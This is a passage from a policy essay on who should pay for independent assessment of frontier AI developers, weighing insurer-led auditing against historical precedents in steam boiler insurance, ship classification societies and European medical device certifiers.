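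Philanthropy could afford the whole $30 million, which is about 3% of what Coefficient Giving expected to give away in 2026. But a developer that must have an audit every year needs an auditor whose grant won't run out. Donors are better placed to fund work that no law requires, such as repeating an official assessment or investigating a risk that the official auditors left out. There may soon be many assessments to repeat once the companies in the White House accord have hired their auditors, although Stan notes that those auditors have no deadline.

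Placing government evaluators inside companies would cost much more, mainly because of computing. Stationing ten CAISI evaluators at each of six developers would cost $24 million a year, assuming $400,000 per evaluator for salary and overheads. METR's inquiry at OpenAI used about $22,000 worth of computing per person per day. At that rate, 60 evaluators working 220 days a year would use about $290 million worth. Even a tenth of that would exceed the cost of employing them. The SAFE AI Act would therefore need either a budget several times the one in the June draft or a clause requiring developers to supply the computing free. Free computing would threaten independence less if the law fixed the amount and barred developers from withdrawing it after a bad report.

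## The case for making insurers pay for assessment

Donors and governments lose no income when an assessment is unfavourable, but they also lose little when it misses a danger. An insurer that has promised to pay for the resulting harm could lose a great deal. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) therefore proposes that insurers replace independent verification organisations (IVOs).

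Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes making developers liable for the harm their models do to other people and requiring them to insure against those claims up to a set amount. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk and lose the client to a cheaper rival if it overestimated it, so it would want accurate information and would hire specialists or outside evaluators to get it. A paid auditor suffers for leniency only if somebody exposes it, whereas an insurer has to pay a valid claim even if nobody can show that it assessed the developer carelessly.

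The insurer would also monitor the developer after selling the policy, and could require it to fix problems before extending cover. Policies would last a year, and a major change such as a new frontier training run would require a new assessment. Weil expects insurers to charge more when there is little evidence, which would give developers a reason to give assessors access to their systems. The government would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

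Setting that minimum is harder than it sounds, because it largely determines how much assessment an insurer buys. Let *A* be the cost of an assessment and *L* the amount of cover. Let *d* be how far the assessment, and the repairs it leads to, reduce the yearly chance of a full claim. The assessment pays for itself when

*d* × *L* > *A*

An insurer may buy somewhat more assessment than this suggests, because assessments also help it set prices and turn away risky clients. But an insurer without much at stake has little reason to examine clients closely.

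Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American body whose safety mark appears on electrical goods. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned down buildings, much as marine insurers had prompted the first classification of ships. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests. Weil thinks this still works because a product's buyers are usually the people it could hurt, so they insist on safety, but a frontier model can harm people who never bought it.

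American car insurers still jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars for safety. Joint funding avoids a problem that a single insurer would face. If one insurer paid for a thorough assessment and the client showed the result to a rival, the rival could offer a lower price because it hadn't paid for the work.

### Steam boilers

Steam boilers are the best historical test of the idea. Recorded explosions in Britain rose from 104 in the 1840s to 483 in the 1860s, and deaths rose from 209 to 710, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Better records and the spread of steam power explain part of the increase.

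Steam users in Manchester founded an inspection association in 1855, partly to keep government inspectors away. Members paid it thirty shillings a year for each boiler. The association lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up. Dissatisfaction with this led to companies that sold inspection and insurance together, the first in 1859. The association objected that insurance would make owners careless, a problem now called moral hazard. But it lost so much business to the insurers that in 1864 it began accepting financial liability for the boilers it inspected.

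Insurers did not always inspect, however. Owners often bought a token policy, perhaps for £100, to get a cheap inspection, and the insurer sometimes decided that such a small risk wasn't worth a visit. If an inspection cut the yearly chance of an explosion from six in 10,000 to one in 10,000, it would save the insurer an average of one shilling a year on a £100 policy. If the inspection cost thirty shillings, the policy would have to cover £3,000 before the inspection paid for itself.

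*Steam Boilers*, an 1880 report in the Inangahua Times, describes a boiler in Halifax that burst and killed six people. The boiler had been insured since 1871 but had gone more than four years without an internal examination. The Manchester association's chief engineer commented that competent inspections cost insurers more than letting boilers burst and paying compensation. The association was the insurers' rival, but the sums above suggest that the engineer had a point.

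The law also kept the insurers' bills low. For much of the century, injured workers had little chance of winning damages from an employer, so an insurer could ignore much of the harm an explosion did to people. Weil's scheme would need strong liability rules to keep insurers from ignoring such harm.

It's unclear how many explosions the insurers prevented. Bartrip reports that inspected boilers had good safety records, but their owners may have been more careful anyway, and fewer than one in five British boilers were under independent inspection in 1870. Insurers could refuse to renew a policy but could not shut down a dangerous boiler, and some of the boilers they rejected stayed in use with disastrous results. British explosions fell from 66 in 1870 to 38 in 1885 while the number of boilers grew. Stronger steel, better construction and a new law on employers' liability may all have contributed.

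In 1880, after fourteen years in business, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company recorded 170 boiler explosions and 259 deaths in the United States, as Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported at the time. But the company could protect only the boilers whose owners bought its inspections.

The German record looks better. According to TÜV Rheinland, a descendant of the early inspection associations, Germany had 18 explosions among 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from 3 per 10,000 boilers to 1. The first association, founded after the brewery explosion of 1865, also insured boilers. After 1871, according to the broadcaster DW, members of such associations could avoid state inspection. German owners therefore had a strong reason to join that British owners lacked. This supports Weil's case for compulsion,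 but the figures don't show how much of the fall was due to insurance, inspection or better boilers.

### What happened in cyber insurance

A developer that can't choose a lenient assessor may still choose an undemanding insurer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that this happened when insurers began to cover cyberattacks. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had configured its encryption. Better checks existed, but many insurers avoided them for fear of annoying clients. Insurers mostly based premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing.

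Insurers also learned less from attacks than they could have. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been in place, because the record could help someone sue the client. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers, since experts don't agree on which safeguards work. They want governments to require reports of AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect the data.

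In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan clients' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. Trout also argues that even crude premiums can restrain developers, because a developer that deploys more AI would pay more. Such premiums might slow the industry, but they wouldn't fund careful assessment. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but did the research before taking the job.

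Competition creates a further problem even when every insurer is honest. When three insurers estimate the risk of covering the same developer, the lowest quote will tend to come from the one that has underestimated the risk most, just as the best of three honest test results tends to be too high. Claims soon correct the mistake when accidents are common, but an insurer covering rare disasters could collect premiums for decades before discovering it.

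Nuclear power offers some reassurance that insurers can estimate the risk of rare accidents. Trout reports that in the 1970s insurers expected one serious incident in roughly every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved to be about the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one in every 20,000 years. But nuclear insurers pooled their cover, so they had less reason than ordinary insurers to underbid one another.

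### Insurers are backing away from AI

By April 2026, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). More than 60 insurers have filed for such exclusions. W.R. Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use the exclusions, and AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to.

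These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but developers also struggle to find cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay five times as much, from its own funds, to settle a single copyright case. Insurers usually spread risk over unrelated clients, but they fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of claims at once. They also know too little about what they would be covering. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers can't properly evaluate frontier models whose developers restrict access to them.

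A few specialist firms now insure against AI failures. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of cover per client against risks such as inaccurate output, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. AIUC comes closest to what Weil wants because it requires clients to meet a safety standard for AI agents, and outsiders check their compliance every quarter. Its clients include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

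Such policies are too small to justify the cost of deep assessment of a frontier developer. By the formula above, an insurer with $50 million at stake would break even on a $5 million audit only if the audit cut the yearly chance of a full claim by 10 percentage points. The required cut falls to 1.7 points with $300 million at stake and 0.05 points with $10 billion.

A law could require $10 billion of cover, but insurers might not sell it. Weil argues that if a developer has to slow down because it can't afford the premium, the system is working. That argument is weaker if no insurer will quote a price. Developers might then set up captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company, as OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored doing. A captive could meet the legal requirement while leaving the developer in charge of its own assessor, so the law would have to exclude captives or make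 them pass most of the risk to outside insurers.

According to CSIS, the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect the shortage to end as a dedicated insurance market develops, as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS worries that this could take decades and recommends licensing IVOs to give insurers the information they lack. Fathom, the non-profit that promotes IVOs, sponsored the CSIS paper. Still, licensed IVOs and insurance can work together if the insurer, rather than the developer, chooses the IVO. Insurers need the help because, as Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which Trout co-wrote, concedes, nobody yet has sophisticated risk models for frontier AI.

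### Losses too large to insure

Weil accepts that insurance can't cover the worst cases. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost more. An insurer would go bankrupt before paying that much, so for these risks it has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones. Weil would also keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect, so the government would need some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

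Weil also argues that the same precautions reduce both ordinary and catastrophic harm. Better containment of AI agents, for instance, could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face and might prevent something much worse. But the overlap is incomplete. An insurer has little financial reason to test whether a model could help someone start a pandemic if the pandemic would produce either no claims or more than the insurer could pay, and evaluations of frontier models exist largely to find dangers of this kind.

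Several proposals would put more money behind the largest risks:

- **Catastrophe bonds.** Investors put up money that they lose if a defined disaster occurs, and the developer pays them interest in return. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to have such cover.
- **Shared liability with state backing.** Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every American nuclear operator helps pay for an accident at any reactor once the damage exceeds the operator's own insurance. A report by AIUC and others, which CSIS describes, suggests about $500 million of private cover for AI, then an industry fund in the low tens of billions, and federal money above that.
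- **Mutual insurance.** Trout proposes that AI companies form a non-profit insurer that they own together. If they refused, the government could require them to buy cover from a joint pool of insurers.

State backing could weaken insurers' incentive to assess if it came too early, because they would ignore losses that taxpayers had agreed to cover. CSIS therefore wants federal money to be used only after the industry's own. It also points out that a reactor accident happens in one known place, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and lawyers could spend years arguing over whether those losses counted as a single disaster.

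A mutual is a more promising way to fund assessment. If six developers shared losses equally, the other five would bear five-sixths of any loss that one caused, so they would have good reason to want that developer inspected thoroughly. However, all six might prefer lenient inspection of a risk they shared, and they would need to trust the inspectors not to pass secrets to competitors. American law already exempts insurers from much federal antitrust law, which would remove one obstacle, but the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a rival.

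Weil has also proposed letting courts award punitive damages after near misses, so that a developer would pay for a catastrophe it had almost caused. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that courts would estimate the risk erratically and that developers might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. Trout instead proposes a compulsory government insurance programme. Developers would pay a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the fee would rise with the estimated risk of disaster.

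The government would get its risk estimates from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Each respondent would give an estimate and predict what the others would say. Respondents would be paid using a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which gives more for answers that prove more common than respondents predicted. In theory, respondents earn the most by answering honestly if most of the others are honest. A developer would still want to play down its own risks to lower its fee, so Trout suggests leaving its answers out when calculating that fee. It could also exaggerate the risks to raise its competitors' fees, which is one reason independent experts would have to outnumber developers.

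The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. Under the standard formula, five gifts of $1 million would bring a project $25 million in total, while a single gift of $5 million would attract no public money.

Trout argues that a survey would cost less than inspections and let developers report what their private information implies about risk without revealing the information itself. But outside experts can't estimate the danger of a model they know little about. The government could use some of the fees to commission assessments, which the programme wouldn't otherwise fund, and give the results to the experts before they answer.

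## Did shipowners shop for lenient classification societies?

Marine insurers set up the first ship register in the 1760s to find out which ships were fit to insure. Shipowners now hire and pay the classification societies that grew out of it. Owners of ships in poor condition change societies more often than other owners, but it is harder to establish whether societies have lowered their standards to win their business.

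### How a ship gets its certificate

A classification society writes technical rules for ships, surveys ships against those rules and issues certificates. The rules mainly cover hull strength and the reliability of machinery such as engines and steering gear. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) represents the large societies, and its members class more than 90% of the world's cargo-carrying tonnage. According to IACS's *Classification societies* (2022), a society's engineers review the plans of a new ship, and its surveyors visit the shipyard and the factories that make key parts and attend the sea trials. If they are satisfied, the ship is "in class".

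To stay in class, the ship has to pass surveys on a five-year cycle. The annual survey is a general examination that takes between a few hours and a few days. A more thorough survey comes about halfway through the cycle. The special survey at the end can take several weeks and usually involves taking the ship out of the water and measuring the steel's thickness with ultrasound. A surveyor who finds a defect can set a deadline for repairs, and the society can suspend the ship's class if the owner misses it.

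Surveyors check only a sample of a ship's structure and may board the ship only once a year. Between visits, the society relies on the owner to report damage. IACS therefore insists that a certificate shows only that the ship complies with the society's rules and doesn't guarantee that it is seaworthy.

Insurers typically make class a condition of cover, according to the lawyer Stephen Shapiro's *Navigating a Risk-Filled Sea* (2020). Charterers also look for it when they hire a ship. A society that withdraws class can therefore put a ship out of business, unless the owner finds another society. More than 50 organisations worldwide offer some form of classification.

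Classification societies also inspect ships for governments. Every ship flies the flag of a state, which has a duty under international law to make sure the ship is safe, and many states hand the inspections to the societies. Piniella, Rodríguez-Díaz and colleagues (2015) point out in *Maritime Transport Safety Control* that some states have little choice, since Antigua and Barbuda or Saint Vincent and the Grenadines would need practically their whole population to inspect the ships on their registers. The owner normally pays for these inspections too. One survey can serve both the insurer and the flag state, so a lenient surveyor can mislead both at once.

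### The Green Book and the Red Book

The early register belonged to the underwriters, who insured ships. According to the University of Oxford's *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping*, underwriters held almost all of the 11 seats on the register's committee. The register was for subscribers only, and members who showed their copy to an outsider faced a fine. It graded hulls by letter and equipment by number, the origin of the expression "A1".

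In 1797 the committee changed its rules to favour ships built in London. A London-built ship could stay in the first class for thirteen years, while an identical ship built in another British port could stay for only eight. Angry shipowners backed a rival register, which first appeared in 1799. People called it the Red Book, after its cover, and called the underwriters' register the Green Book.

Shapiro reports that the Red Book was soon accused of currying favour with owners through "undue leniency in classification". The underwriters' register responded by relaxing its own rules, and underwriters lost confidence in both. This looks like catering to owners, even though they were not paying for it. Both books were funded by subscriptions, and neither charged for listing a ship. The underwriters' register apparently gave way because it needed owners' cooperation and faced a rival. Some of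 the change may have been justified, however, because the rule favouring London was unfair to good ships built elsewhere.

The competition nearly ruined both registers. By 1833 the Green Book had 163 subscribers and the Red Book 75. The two merged the next year as Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping, under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. The new register attracted 721 subscribers in its first year, about three times the combined 1833 total.

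It is hard to date when the cost moved to shipowners, though historians often place the change at the merger. Insurers still contributed at the start, when London's four big marine insurance companies subscribed 100 guineas each and Lloyd's, the insurance market, gave £1,000 towards the new surveyors, according to The Original Record's *Owners of British and Foreign Merchantmen plying from British Ports*. *The Lloyd's Register Archive* (Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the minutes of the finance committee, which might have settled the matter, no longer exist. Owners were clearly paying by the end of the century, because Lloyd's Register's key to a Register Book from that period lists "non-payment of fees" as a reason for withdrawing a ship's class. Owners had gained a third of the seats on the committee in 1834, perhaps well before they paid most of the cost.

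The merged society tried to make its surveyors hard to influence. It paid most of them £150 to £200 a year, when a skilled city worker earned about £50, and banned them from investing in ships they surveyed. The Oxford study adds that it moved them frequently between ports to keep them from growing too close to local shipbuilders. But Jones (2023), in *Local knowledge, global change*, found from the society's staff records that the vast majority of surveyors recruited in the 1830s spent their whole surveying career in one port, where many had lived before. John Oakshott, who surveyed ships at Portsmouth, kept running a coal business with the committee's permission.

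Jones's account is probably the more reliable one because it rests on the careers of individual surveyors. The committee in London worried about these local ties, and from 1840 a group of its senior people toured a few ports each year to check surveyors' work. This was an early back-check, although the society was checking itself.

### Class-hopping

Class-hopping means moving a ship from one classification society to another, usually to escape a strict one. Many owners change societies for other reasons, such as to keep a newly bought second-hand ship in the same society as the rest of the fleet, or to get a better price. Societies compete for this business. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) asks in its *Transfer of Class FAQs* whether changing to ABS is difficult, and answers, "Not at all." Lloyd's Register promises in *Transfer of class* to make the move "as straightforward and seamless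 as possible". Members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) have agreed rules on transfers, which limit how much a ship can escape by moving among them.

The best data on hopping come from port state control, the system under which countries inspect foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can detain a ship that falls badly short of international standards until the owner fixes it. The owner doesn't hire these inspectors and can't replace them, so their findings are a fairly independent check on the societies' work. Most European coastal states coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU).

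Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, used six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships to estimate how likely a ship was to change its flag and how likely it was to change its society. They used a bivariate probit model, a statistical method for two yes-or-no outcomes that may share hidden causes, such as an owner who neglects standards generally. Ships in relatively bad condition were more likely to change flag and society, as were ships that had changed before, which suggests that certain ships or owners switch habitually.

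That finding is consistent with certifier shopping, but Cariou and Wolff were testing a slightly different motive. Port authorities decide which ships to inspect partly by flag and society, so an owner can change either to attract fewer inspections. An owner with that aim would want a society with a good reputation among port inspectors, which is unlikely to be the most lenient one. Their study therefore provides good evidence that worse ships move more, but we can't tell from a count of moves whether they moved to more lenient societies.

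Individual cases can sometimes show that a shipowner switched classification societies in the hope of more lenient treatment. TradeWinds, a shipping newspaper, reports on the *Transatlantic*, a small cargo ship whose move between societies is reportedly an example of this practice, known as "class jumping".

Port inspections seem to do some good. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied 874 repeated inspections of ships in Swedish data from 1996 to 2001. Inspectors found 63% fewer deficiencies at the next inspection. The true effect may be smaller, because a ship inspected at its worst will tend to look better on the next visit whatever the owner does.

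### Bad ships or lax societies?

*On ship Detentions* (2023) reports that port inspectors detained 2.94% of the ships they inspected in 2021, down from 3.88% in 2019. According to TradeWinds, Nordic marine insurers found in 2018 that ships under 10,000 gross tons were seven to nine times more likely to become total losses if port inspectors had detained them in the previous three years.

Detention rates differ between societies, but the rates for small societies are uncertain because they are based on few inspections. Abuja MoU's *Report of Annual Port State Inspection Data (APSID 2024)*, which covers West and Central African ports, records 1,727 inspections of ships classed by DNV, Lloyd's Register and Japan's Nippon Kaiji Kyokai, and six detentions, or 0.35%. Inspectors detained two of the six ships they inspected from a much smaller society, the International Register of Shipping, so its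 true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. Even 4% would be more than ten times the big societies' rate. But Dromon Bureau of Shipping, another small society, had no detentions in 13 inspections. *Port state control inspections in the European Union* (Graziano, Cariou and colleagues, 2017) found that inspectors also differ in what they detect and how readily they detain a ship, even within the EU.

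A gap in detentions can arise in two ways. Owners of bad ships may seek out societies that are cheap or have always been undemanding. A society may also lower its standards to win business, so that the ships it classes get worse. The University of Greenwich describes the first process, noting that owners of substandard ships tend to avoid high-quality societies.

Suppose two societies, A and B, each class 500 ships, 50 of them in poor condition. Port inspectors visit every ship once and detain 20% of the poor ships and 1% of the good ones. The table compares two cases. In the first, 40 poor ships move from A to B. In the second, B relaxes its standards and 30 of its good ships deteriorate.

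| Situation | A's detention rate | B's detention rate | Total detentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.9% | 2.9% | 29 |
| 40 poor ships move from A to B | 1.4% | 4.2% | 29 |
| B relaxes its standards | 2.9% | 4.0% | 35 |

B looks about equally bad in both cases, so a league table of societies can't distinguish them. Relaxed standards increase the total, while ships simply changing societies leaves it unchanged. Those changes still do harm if A would have made the 40 owners repair their ships. Piniella and colleagues found that the actual fleet as a whole has been getting safer, which counts against a general collapse of standards. But better designs and more port inspections could have hidden a modest decline in standards.

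Researchers could learn more by following the same ship before and after it changes society. If port inspectors find more defects afterwards, the new society may be less demanding, although an owner who plans to spend less on maintenance might change society for that reason. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020) takes a similar approach to flags, using the life histories of 1,715 large merchant ships. States sell flags of convenience to foreign owners, often with little checking of their ships. Individual ships became more likely to use these flags over time, so the growth in their use came from owners switching flags and not just from a changing mix of ships. Companies also became more likely to change the flags of their other ships in the three months after losing one at sea, which Vuillemey interprets as cost-cutting by companies short of money. Shipowners clearly shop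 for flags, so they probably shop for societies at least sometimes.

The best modern evidence that competition puts pressure on classification societies' standards comes from the societies themselves. In MarineLink's *What Should be the Role of Class?* (2003), Robert Somerville, then president of ABS, complained that shipyards played one society off against another to save 250 tons of steel in a supertanker weighing about 38,000 tons. That is less than 1% of the ship's weight, but a yard can repeat the saving on every ship it builds. In the same article, a senior figure at the German society Germanischer Lloyd warned that pressure to build cheaply might threaten safety. IACS members responded by adopting common rules for the hulls of oil tankers and bulk carriers, which took effect in 2006. Common rules stop a yard from choosing the society that requires the least steel, but they do much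 less to stop surveyors from applying the rules leniently.

### Three wrecks

In 1986 a crack opened in the hull of the *Nicholas H*, a loaded cargo ship crossing the Atlantic. A surveyor for Nippon Kaiji Kyokai first recommended permanent repairs, which would have been slow and expensive. The owners balked and arranged temporary ones. The surveyor then let the ship sail on condition that it had further repairs after unloading. The temporary repairs failed the next day, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The ship sank about a week later, after its crew had been rescued.

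Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of an owner resisting a strict recommendation and getting a milder one, though the surveyor may honestly have thought that the temporary repairs would hold. The cargo's owners sued the society in Britain, and in 1995 the House of Lords ruled that it owed them no duty of care. This meant that a society did not have to compensate cargo owners for losses its carelessness caused. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, feared that liability would make societies reluctant to survey the ships that most needed it.

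The *Erika*, a tanker built in 1975 and registered in Malta, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Others sink in Erika's wake* reports that four societies had classed it at different times and that critics thought changing societies was too easy. The last, Italy's RINA, took over in 1998 and carried out the special survey that year, when a shipyard in Montenegro replaced some corroded steel. In November 1999 a RINA surveyor noticed corrosion and asked for a closer examination by the end of January, but let the ship keep trading. It sank less than three weeks later. French investigators concluded that corrosion had fatally weakened the hull.

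In 2008, a Paris court convicted RINA of causing pollution through negligence, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. RINA argued that Malta's sovereign immunity covered it because it had certified the ship on Malta's behalf, but the courts held that it had given up any immunity by taking part in the case. RINA, the oil company Total, and the men who owned and managed the ship were together held liable for about €200 million in damages.

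The *Erika* had changed classification societies repeatedly, and the last one missed or tolerated serious corrosion, so the case is at least consistent with shopping. However, Total, the charterer, had also vetted the ship at its own expense and passed it, and the court found that vetting careless too.

The *Prestige* was not a case of hopping between societies, since ABS had classed the tanker from its construction in 1976. The Bahamas-flagged ship began to break up in bad weather in November 2002 on its way from the Baltic to Asia, according to ITIC (2024), an insurer of shipping professionals. It spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of fuel oil, much of which reached the coast of north-west Spain. The ship had passed a special survey in China in 2001, after a yard replaced corroded steel, and an annual survey in Dubai six months before it sank.

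Nobody has firmly established why the hull failed. A Spanish criminal court said in 2013 that it could not determine the exact cause. Spain's decision to send the damaged ship out to sea made the pollution worse. Spain sued ABS in New York for about $1 billion, but an American appeals court ruled for ABS in 2012 because Spain had too little evidence that ABS had acted recklessly.

Negligence was enough to convict RINA, but RINA had to pay damages only because France's highest court found that it had been reckless. Spain lost to ABS because it could not prove recklessness, and the cargo owners in Britain could not sue for negligence. A classification society may therefore pay no damages for carelessness, but it will certainly lose fees if a client leaves.

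### Tankers under sanctions

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 forced many tanker owners to seek new certificates for reasons that had little to do with their ships' condition. Lloyd's Register, DNV, Bureau Veritas and ABS stopped serving Russian ships within weeks, and IACS withdrew the membership of the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping that March. The societies dropped paying clients quickly once serving them risked legal penalties under sanctions.

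Many of the ships soon moved to another society. Reuters reported in June 2022 that the Indian Register of Shipping had certified more than 80 ships managed by a Dubai subsidiary of Sovcomflot, Russia's state-controlled shipping company. India had not joined the sanctions, so this was legal there. The Indian society was an IACS member and had to apply IACS's minimum technical requirements. The move is evidence that owners can easily replace a society, but not that the replacement was technically lax.

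*Challenges of false-flagged vessels in maritime safety & compliance*, by the international marine insurers' association IUMI, reports a "staggering increase" between 2022 and 2025 in ships that claim a flag without the state's permission. It attributes the rise partly to reputable registries expelling large numbers of ships. No state supervises a falsely flagged ship's safety certificates, whoever issued them. Strict registries and classification societies can drop bad clients, but their ships may keep sailing unless ports refuse them or buyers refuse their oil.

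### What the societies say in their defence

Classification societies deny that shipowners' fees make them dependent. IACS describes a society as an "independent, self-regulating, externally audited body" with no commercial interest in designing, owning, operating or insuring ships. Lloyd's Register belongs to a charitable foundation and ABS is a non-profit, so neither has shareholders. But a non-profit still has salaries to pay, and it loses income when a shipowner moves to another society.

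Somerville said in 2003 that it was "immaterial to us who pays", but that societies had to charge for their work. He added that if the industry thought the existing system worked, it should put an end to the criticism. He has a point, because surveyors have to be paid under any system, and if insurers or states paid instead, they would probably pass the cost on to owners. But that is not a reason for the owner to choose the society as well.

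The societies also argue that their power is limited, since an owner controls a ship all year while surveyors visit for a few hours or days. Jim Harrison, then legal director of Lloyd's Register, complained that shipowners had limited liability for oil spills while societies could face unlimited claims. Judging by the three wrecks, courts have treated the societies better than his complaint suggests.

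Some societies do turn away bad ships. By August 2003, DNV had removed 32 ships from its register that year under a scheme to find substandard ones. It had another 40 under special surveillance and was hiring 40 more surveyors. DNV called serious quality failures the biggest threat to public confidence in shipping. It acted soon after the *Prestige* sank, when European governments were considering criminal penalties for pollution, so fear of regulation may have been part of its motive.

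The strongest argument for letting shipowners pay classification societies is the safety record. According to the insurer Allianz, the world lost 27 large ships in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the early 1990s, even though the fleet had grown. IACS members classed most of that fleet, and shipowners paid them throughout. The fall doesn't prove that client payment is harmless, because port inspections, double hulls and better navigation also made ships safer. But it does show that safety doesn't have to decline steadily when clients pay their assessors.

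The good record is mainly that of the large societies. When the EU first regulated classification in 1994, it wrote in its directive that "a large number" of existing societies could not be relied on to apply the rules properly. Somerville himself thought a good record was not enough. He expected every tanker spill to raise doubts about the whole system, and he doubted that the societies would reform it on their own, partly because "the collective courage does not exist".

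## Did Europe's medical device certifiers compete on leniency?

Much of the evidence about classification societies comes from ships that switched societies or sank. The evidence on medical devices is more direct. In 2012, reporters posing as a manufacturer asked European certifiers what they could do for a client, and several offered to help get a dangerous hip implant onto the market. But the reporters recorded mostly sales talk, and the worst scandal of the period, over French breast implants, had at least as much to do with fraud and weak rules as with fees.

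### One certificate for the whole of Europe

In the 1990s the EU set up a system that let manufacturers sell a device in every member state after a single assessment. Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, explained the rules to Parliament in 2012 in *HC 163 Regulation of medical implants*. Devices fell into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Manufacturers could declare that their own class I devices met the requirements. Riskier devices had to be assessed by a notified body, an organisation (usually a private company) that a European state had designated for this work. By 2012, class III included heart valves, total hip replacements and breast implants.

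The manufacturer could choose any of the 70 to 80 notified bodies, in any country, that covered its type of device. It signed a contract with that body and paid it a fee. If it passed the assessment, the manufacturer put the CE mark on the device and could sell it throughout the EU without further checks.

Notified bodies mostly examined documents and quality systems. For a class IIb implant, the body usually visited the factory once a year to look at design, production and complaint handling, and it read a sample of the technical files. For class III devices, it also reviewed each product's file. Harkin (2024), in *A qualitative study exploring policy-amenable factors influencing medical device-related patient safety*, stresses that none of this required evidence that a device worked clinically.

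Manufacturers of implants had to supply clinical data, but the data could come from a similar device. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 6th March 2013* (2013), Andrew Miller, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, warned that if each new implant differs slightly from the last, a chain of approvals can end with one very unlike the original. Notified bodies could also be lenient without breaking any rule. The BMJ (2012), a medical journal, told Miller's committee that each body decided how much clinical data to demand, even for the riskiest devices.

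To protect assessors' independence, guidance in the European Commission's *Designation and Monitoring of Notified Bodies* (2001) barred their staff from advising a manufacturer on the design or marketing of a product under assessment. Staff pay also could not depend on the number or results of their inspections. The pay rule shielded individual inspectors, but their employer could still lose a client by refusing a certificate.

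Because a certificate from any one certifier was valid everywhere, the manufacturer of a bad device needed only one certifier to approve it. Suppose one certifier in ten would approve a device that ought to fail, and a manufacturer tries them at random, one after another. Its chance of approval is 10% with the first certifier, 52% by the seventh and 88% by the twentieth. A manufacturer that knew which certifiers were lenient would need fewer attempts.

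### The invented hip

The BMJ and the *Daily Telegraph* invented an implant called the Changi TMH ("total metal hip"), modelled on a hip that its maker had recalled worldwide. In such hips, a metal ball moves in a metal socket and can shed metal into the body. The reporters disclosed this fault in their dossier, which stated that tests had found potentially toxic levels of metal ions, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). They took the dossier to 14 notified bodies in five countries.

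The reporters got furthest in Slovakia, where they submitted a full application and paid for the processing, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk's *Deborah Cohen, BMJ investigator*. The Slovak body told them that their documents were good enough for certification, subject to a factory visit. *Geprüft in Südkorea, zugelassen in Europa* (2012), from the German plastic surgeons' society DGPRÄC, reports that four of the 14 bodies had raised concerns by the time of publication, but none had told the reporters that certification was impossible.

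The reporters also recorded what staff said to win their business. The table draws on these accounts and on two others, The Daily Telegraph's *faulty medical implants investigation* (2012) and Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*.

| Organisation | What its staff told the reporters | Its later response |
|---|---|---|
| ITC, Czech Republic | It was on the side of manufacturers, not patients | It had obeyed the law |
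| ITC's partner in Seoul | No client had ever been rejected | It was a private talk, with some exaggeration |
| EVPU, Slovakia | It would "cross the line" and give advice | No comment |
| TÜV Hungary | It found a way to certify every product | It denied the remarks |
| SGS, Hungary | How to sell a Chinese hip as a European one | Its technical review would have stopped the hip |

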